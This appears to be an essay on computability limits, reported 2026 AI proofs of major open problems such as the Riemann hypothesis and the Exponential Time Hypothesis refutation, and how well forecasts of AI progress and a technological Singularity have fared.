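Some cases are easy. A program that counts to ten stops, and one that keeps adding 1 forever doesn't. Others involve very deep mathematics. Consider a program that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each number n, it adds up all the whole numbers that divide n and compares the total with the limit H + e^H × ln H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. It stops at the first number whose total is above its limit. The divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the limit for 12 is about 28.3, so the program moves on to 13. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey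 Lagarias proved that this program runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which is about prime numbers, in 1859, and nobody could prove it until November 2026.

A perfect halting tester would have settled the matter at once, but no such program can exist. It would have to read any program's code and input and always report correctly whether that program stops. If somebody wrote one, a programmer could use it to write a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes a program's code and runs the tester to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code. Contrary then loops forever if the tester reports that the program stops, and stops if the tester reports that it runs forever. When Contrary is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever the tester reports about it, so the tester is wrong.

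The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had already proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. Turing's result gives a short route to much the same conclusion. If such a set of axioms led only to true statements and settled whether each program stops, a computer could test any program by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the question. That would be a perfect halting tester, which Turing proved impossible. So if the axioms lead only to true statements, there are programs that run forever but that the axioms can't prove run forever. Adding an axiom can settle one of these cases, but the same argument applies to the enlarged set.

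These limits apply to every computer, however fast or intelligent. They rule out a general method, but they don't make any particular question unanswerable. For example, Lagarias's program is a case of the halting problem, and mathematicians now know that it never stops. The limits also leave much room for progress. By 2024 mathematicians had settled the halting problem for every machine of Turing's type with five internal states, and they know of a machine with fewer than 750 states whose behaviour the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle.

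### Penrose's argument that minds are not machines

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem shows human mathematicians can do something no computer can. If he was right, the intelligence explosion might never start, because nobody could program a machine to match a human mind.

For any machine that produces only true statements of arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a statement, G, that amounts to "this machine will never produce G". If the machine produced G, then G would be false, and the machine produces no false statements. It therefore never produces G, which makes G true. A mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true even though the machine can never produce it, so Penrose concluded that the mathematician isn't a machine of this kind.

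The standard reply is that the reasoning proves only that *if* the machine never errs, then G is true. A machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the machine never errs, and people are poor judges of this even for short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought were sound, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1901. If a mathematician's brain is a machine, it is an enormously complicated one that sometimes makes mistakes, and nobody could verify its program by reading it.

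Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should apply to their shared standards rather than to one person's brain. But somebody would still have to write out those standards as a program and know that the program was consistent. The events of 2026 show that machines either have the insight Penrose described or can solve, without it, problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century. They don't strictly refute Penrose, because a machine can find new proofs without that insight.

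### From 5 percent to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

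In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. A few days later, a team at DeepMind settled nine more of Erdős's problems with a system called AlphaProof Nexus (Aaronson, 2026).

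The computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested in May that such results might remain rare. On 1 September, after OpenAI had solved ten more problems, he told his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow that he would write about AI again when it solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. They agreed that this might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved one, as Gasarch (2026) reports in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*.

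The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow governed by them can break down in finite time. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the equations as "fatally flawed" in light of the proof. The equations can produce a finite-time singularity, although real water never reaches infinite speed.

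On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) counts 372 major open problems among the results, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706 significant results. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems where even a good approximation is hard to find. Suppose a company wants to split its staff into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on different teams. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best possible split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is as hard as solving the hardest puzzles of this kind exactly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) also highlights the proof that L = BPL, which means that flipping coins gives no extra power to a computer with very little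 memory.

Later that month AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In November they proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups and then the Riemann hypothesis. On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month. Rotating a ball leaves the line through its poles in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operation of a certain type on an infinite-dimensional space similarly keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, and the counterexample shows that some do not. The paper is signed "Claude" and is only five pages long.

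All this is still far from settling every question people care about. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given for the October release, so OpenAI must have tried it on several thousand problems. New questions also replace old ones, sometimes within weeks.

### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which every condition has three parts, at least one of which must hold. For example, a party host might require that Alice comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away. The task is to decide whether any guest list meets all the conditions. With n possible guests there are 2^n lists, or about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred guests.

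Better methods rule out many lists at once. Before October 2026, the best known methods took about 1.31^n steps, so the work doubled with every two or three extra guests instead of with every one. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. If they are right, the work doubles whenever the number of guests rises by some fixed amount, whatever the method.

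Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's new method. The exponent is at most a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n).

If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, this is 0.66n when n is 2^100 and 0.13n when n is 2^10,000. The fraction in front of n keeps shrinking towards zero, so it eventually falls below any constant c a defender of the hypothesis could choose.

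The fraction shrinks so slowly that the method is useless in practice. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The method also gives nothing new for many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

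Machines found the result, and people then made it easier to understand. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits its separate refutation to an internal Claude model. Within days of the announcements, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs designed for simplicity rather than the best possible running time. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to help OpenAI check and study the proof that had refuted their hypothesis. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described an even simpler argument.

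### Conjectured barriers and proved ones

Two years earlier, Gasarch had written down why researchers believed the hypothesis, and he published his account after the hypothesis was disproved, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for a faster method and failed, and it seemed to him that none existed. He noted that this was not mathematical evidence. The failed attempts show how hard the problem is for people, and a new kind of researcher may not find the same things hard.

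Some barriers are proven. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 guarantees that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. In its proof, Contrary runs other programs on their own code for a limited number of steps and then gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within the limit can always match it. One consequence is that perfect play in chess on larger and larger boards takes exponential time, so no intelligence, however great, will find a fast method that always works.

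| Barrier | Basis | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | proved, 1936 | stands |
| Some problems need much more time than others | proved, 1965 | stands |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | conjectured, 1999 | refuted |
| Finding three numbers on a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps | conjectured, 1990s | refuted |
| Certain approximations are very hard to improve (Unique Games) | conjectured, 2002 | proved |
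| The permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant | conjectured, 1979 | proved |
| P ≠ NP | conjectured, 1971 | open |

Anthropic's method broke the three-number barrier by a very small margin. It takes about n^1.9992 steps, which would save roughly 1 percent on a list of a million numbers even with no overhead. Gasarch suggested a new conjecture, that no method can beat n^1.5, and added that the conjecture would last until AI found a method that took n^1.499999 steps.

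AI has also proved limits that were previously only conjectured. The determinant and the permanent are both numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc, and the permanent is the same sum without the minus sign, ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a table with a hundred rows in under a million steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes around 2^100. On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that additions and multiplications cannot produce the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size.

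The biggest question of this kind is whether P equals NP, which means whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Solutions to 3-SAT are quick to check, since anyone can compare a guest list with the conditions. A fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for all the other problems. Gasarch thinks this is a better reason to doubt that such a method exists than the failure to find one. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that the result on permanents raised it to 96.

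For forecasts of the Singularity, expert agreement that something is impossible is much weaker evidence than a proof, and even weaker if it mostly reflects how long people have tried. But doing what experts thought impossible can make no practical difference. A new method for multiplying tables of numbers, the main calculation in AI, shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be. OpenAI's October release reduced the number of steps for tables with n rows to about n^2.25. For 10,000 rows, that is a thousand times fewer than the schoolbook method's n³, but only if the two have the same overhead. Earlier record-setting methods had so much overhead that nobody used them.

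### What the Riemann proof settled

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion. A standard formula estimates this number without looking for any primes, and its answer is only about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, for primes up to x, the formula is never off by more than about √x × ln x / (8π), which is 1.1 million when x is a trillion. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this bound the best possible control over the count. Mathematicians can check the estimate for a trillion by counting, but the hypothesis also covers every larger number, including those too large for any computer to count up to.

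Riemann found that the errors come from the points where a certain function equals zero, called its zeros. Each of the relevant zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of primes. He hypothesized that these zeros all lie on one line, which would keep the waves as small as possible. A single zero off the line would add a larger wave and make the estimate much worse for some numbers. In October AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros out of the region where they would add the largest waves. Experts worked through that proof, and *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) quotes one of them calling the implications "staggering".

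Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, having worked on it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He published no ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Code that passes a Lean check may still prove a slightly different statement from the one people have in mind. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the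 proof.

Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, "relative to set theory". The qualification is needed because Gödel also showed that a consistent set of axioms of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the guarantee for any checker has to depend on an assumption outside the checker. The usual axioms of set theory are about as safe an assumption as mathematicians have.

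*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof. Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, told Patel in March that hybrids of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. The Riemann proof fits that view, but most of the October results don't.

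### Why mathematics moved first

An AI system can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A program such as Lean can then identify the successful attempts, so no person has to read any of them. AI companies can use the same cycle to train models: the model tries a problem, the checker marks the answer, and training makes successful kinds of reasoning more likely. The cycle can take minutes, compared with years for a new drug.

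Mathematicians had also spent centuries stating precise questions and developing tools for answering them, so a machine that could combine those tools had a large backlog to work through. A number theorist quoted by Torres thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Part of the burst in 2026 may therefore be a one-time gain from that earlier work. If so, progress should slow when the accessible problems run out, unless AI systems also become good at inventing concepts and questions.

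Training AI to make conceptual breakthroughs would be harder. No program can mark a new concept as correct on the day someone proposes it, since its value depends on what later mathematicians do with it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this problem with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, including how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough.

### Will AI research be next?

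Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that what happened to mathematics is about to happen to AI research. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the results changed his mind. He now thinks that AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then make so much progress in one year that, by 2030, AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

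AI research resembles mathematics in that a machine can often tell without human help whether an idea has worked, because many experiments produce a number, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Patel's argument also doesn't depend on AI mastering other jobs first. If AI masters AI research first, the improved systems can learn the other jobs.

The comparison is weaker on computing power. Checking a proof takes little of it, but automated AI researchers could run short if they can't learn enough from small experiments. Mathematics has no equivalent bottleneck, so we can't use it to judge whether this one is serious. Proving a theorem also doesn't shorten the generation time, since a company still has to train each new model.

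Another objection is that skill in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is a stronger objection to Patel's second step, from AI research to every other field, than to his first, because AI research is largely mathematics and programming. But AI research also involves choosing which questions are worth an expensive experiment, whereas in mathematics people had already chosen most of the questions for AI.

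*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. Patel largely agrees about ordinary jobs. He has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. The reader's experience is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't automated office work, but poor evidence about whether it will automate AI research.

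The record in mathematics does support part of Patel's case. Within about 16 months, AI went from failing almost all of a set of research-level problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis, so progress in a field can be very fast once checking is automatic and takes little effort. How closely AI research resembles such a field is still uncertain, and the argument about small experiments is more relevant to that question than any theorem.

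### Proof without understanding

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that standard, the AI's 17 million lines are not a proof, because nobody has read them.

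Mathematicians do want more than a verdict, but calling a bare verdict "empty" goes too far. They have written hundreds of papers on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a reliable verdict that it is true would establish those consequences. People have also accepted computer proofs before. In 1976 a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map by checking well over a thousand cases, which would have been impractical by hand.

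People do not yet have the ideas behind the proof. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody can yet say whether Alpöge's proof contains either. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about digesting proofs, until each result has been "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

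People could fall permanently behind in this digestion. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, tells a story in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics, yet mathematical progress stalls. He doesn't offer it as a prediction, but it starts from a real explosion in the number of mathematical papers. A count of papers or theorems doesn't show how much anyone has learned from them.

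So far people have kept up with some results but not others. After the unit distance result in May, mathematicians took ideas from the AI and did almost all the work on a related counterexample themselves. In November three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They said AI had generated the main ideas, which they then checked and simplified.

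The Unique Games proof was much harder to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that it felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that nobody could read it without AI's help. She used an AI model to gather claims scattered across the paper, and she expects to learn a lot from the proof. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version and got one. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same before it released the papers.

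## What forecasters have predicted and how they have fared

In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Earlier experts made the opposite mistake, expecting human-level machines decades too soon. A predicted date is evidence about the Singularity only if forecasters tend to be right, and we now have sixty years of their predictions to check.

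### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," people would build an ultraintelligent machine, but nobody did. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 they still could not.

In 1993 Vinge wrote about the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." It did not occur before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. But in the same talk he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. In that year the best models still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic.

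Kurzweil's two dates have also not yet arrived. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the Singularity for 2045. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, with the winnings going to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges chat by text with a person and a machine and try to identify the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so it is still open.

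Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions can already be checked. In 2010 he reviewed the predictions for 2009 that he had published in 1999, and rated 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers assess them independently, and they rated only around half as true or mostly true. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated only about a quarter as true or mostly true, and most as false.

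His accuracy therefore fell sharply from ten-year to twenty-year predictions, which is a bad sign for a forty-year forecast. In his defence, some of his failed predictions came true late. He expected people to talk to computers in ordinary language by 2019, and within a few years they did. He has also kept to his date of 2029 since 1999, when hardly any expert would have agreed with him, and quite a few now do.

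### What people expect now

Recent forecasts seem to disagree by decades, partly because they answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in April and May. The panel's superforecasters have an excellent record at predicting world events, and most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a US government tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to American adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil, who co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work, gave his own numbers in a debate that Patel published on 27 November.

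| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, when will that happen? | 2050 (median) |
| Its superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |
| Its experts | How likely is AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to the rise of humans? | 11% |
| Its superforecasters | The same | 8.5% |
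| US adults | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% said yes |
| Anthropic staff | The same | 91% said yes |
| Erdil | How likely is an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029? | about 20% |
| Erdil | When will AI automate all work? | 2040 (median) |

The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding. A system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Most of the panel must then agree that such a system exists, which could easily happen years after a laboratory first builds one.

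The panel's date of 2050 also assumes that the event happens before 2100. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that it does and, in that case, a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance at 40 percent by 2050, and at 50 percent only by the late 2050s.

The row about the rise of humans is closer to the explosive reading of the Singularity. It uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. The experts thought AI was most likely to be at level 8 in 2040, and gave that a 35 percent chance.

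The Nobel question is only about whether AI could do the work, whether or not anyone uses it. Its percentages are shares of people, so the 91 percent doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff think a discovery is 91 percent likely. According to a Korean summary of the study, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the Anthropic team also fed each person's answers into the company's economic model. The median result for staff was US economic growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, close to the 20 percent that Nordhaus counted as a singularity. The median for adults was 5.4 percent. These figures depend on the model as well as the answers, since the calculation used beliefs about AI rather than direct forecasts of growth.

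### Asking about an intelligence explosion directly

When AGI will arrive and how fast progress would be afterwards are separate questions. Müller and Bostrom asked experts about both in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, but the estimated chance that superintelligence would follow was only 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. Fisher and Severini criticized the survey's low response rate.

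The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has polled researchers repeatedly since 2016, asks whether an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2023, a little over half of respondents gave the argument at least about an even chance of being correct.

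*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is more recent, but consists of interviews with 25 leading researchers. They disagreed about whether an explosion is possible and when it might come, and the academics were more sceptical than the researchers at AI companies. The study defines an explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". Exponential growth can be slow, so a researcher could accept that it will happen and still reject the idea that it would be explosive.

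Wording can matter even more than the choice of experts. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should be almost the same. Because the wording shifted the date by 69 years, the researchers probably had no firm date in mind.

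Analysing the survey answers adds further uncertainty. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If three people answer 2030, 2050 and 2200, the median is 2050 and the average is 2093, and a headline could report either as what experts think.

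### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

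| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | about 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
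| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's and still much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. At low scores, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. Five such doublings take a score from 2 to 64 percent, whereas adding two points each time would give a forecast of only 12 percent.

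AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. By September it had settled five prominent predictions about AI, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

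The two records are compatible. The Ledger picks the loudest predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts as a miss. By Todd's standard, the same prediction might be only slightly too optimistic. Five cases is also a very small sample. Todd has better evidence on the pace of AI research, while the Ledger gives a useful warning about the dates executives announce.

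### What the errors prove

Forecasters who underestimated progress for 18 months may well still be underestimating it, so Todd's results are a good reason to move dates for AGI earlier. If the panel's experts had assumed half the true pace of progress, for example, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would become 12. The panel also answered before AI solved the famous mathematical problems in the autumn.

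But the misses are correlated. Most of the forecasts in Todd's comparison depended on whether the faster trend would continue. It did, so nearly all of them were too low, and the misses amount to one or two surprises rather than a dozen.

Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They underestimated what AI could do, but not how quickly it would change the economy. A technological Singularity requires both AI's capabilities and its economic effects to grow quickly, and the evidence from these 18 months is encouraging for its supporters only on capabilities.

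A short-run surprise doesn't show what happens later. Progress that beats every forecast until 2027 could still follow an S-curve and slow down in 2032. What happens then depends on the returns to research and on how many experiments researchers need, and no score in Todd's comparison measures either.

Forecasts have also changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters, so a change in who answers can't create a false trend. They moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, almost everyone who changed their date moved it later, and between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again.

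Past failures don't prove the sceptics right either. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave a Singularity a 50 percent chance of ever happening, spread evenly over the next 200 years. By 2026, 61 years had passed without one, which should lower that estimate only to 41 percent. The failures count much more heavily against people who were sure that it would come early, and against their methods. Good's machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, so his feedback loop has not yet been properly tested.

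### Who makes forecasts, and why

In 2012, Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A date about twenty years away is close enough to be exciting, and far enough that the forecaster won't soon have to explain a failure. If many people choose dates for this reason, their agreement is weak evidence that the dates are right.

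Fisher and Severini's doubts about who answers expert surveys apply to company staff too. Anthropic's staff use the best models all day, chose to join an AI company, and may gain financially if it succeeds. Each of these could help explain the gap between 91 and 39 percent, and the survey can't separate their effects. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today, so the staff's optimism is mostly about the future.

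Company leaders have the most obvious interest in predicting rapid progress, because such predictions attract investors and recruits. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Leaders may still be sincere, and Todd's comparison suggests that they have recently been less wrong than neutral observers. They can see unreleased models, which gives them an advantage in forecasting the next year or so, but much less of one in forecasting 2045.

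Money doesn't explain everything that people in the industry say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. Asking for ways to slow their own industry is unlikely to raise its share prices, although warning about a product's power can also advertise it.

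Superforecasters have no comparable stake, but they earned their reputation by predicting political events, mostly within about a year, not technology decades ahead. Among panel members who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on Silver's scale, about twice as much as the experts' did. The superforecasters' average was still just under 8, the level of electricity.
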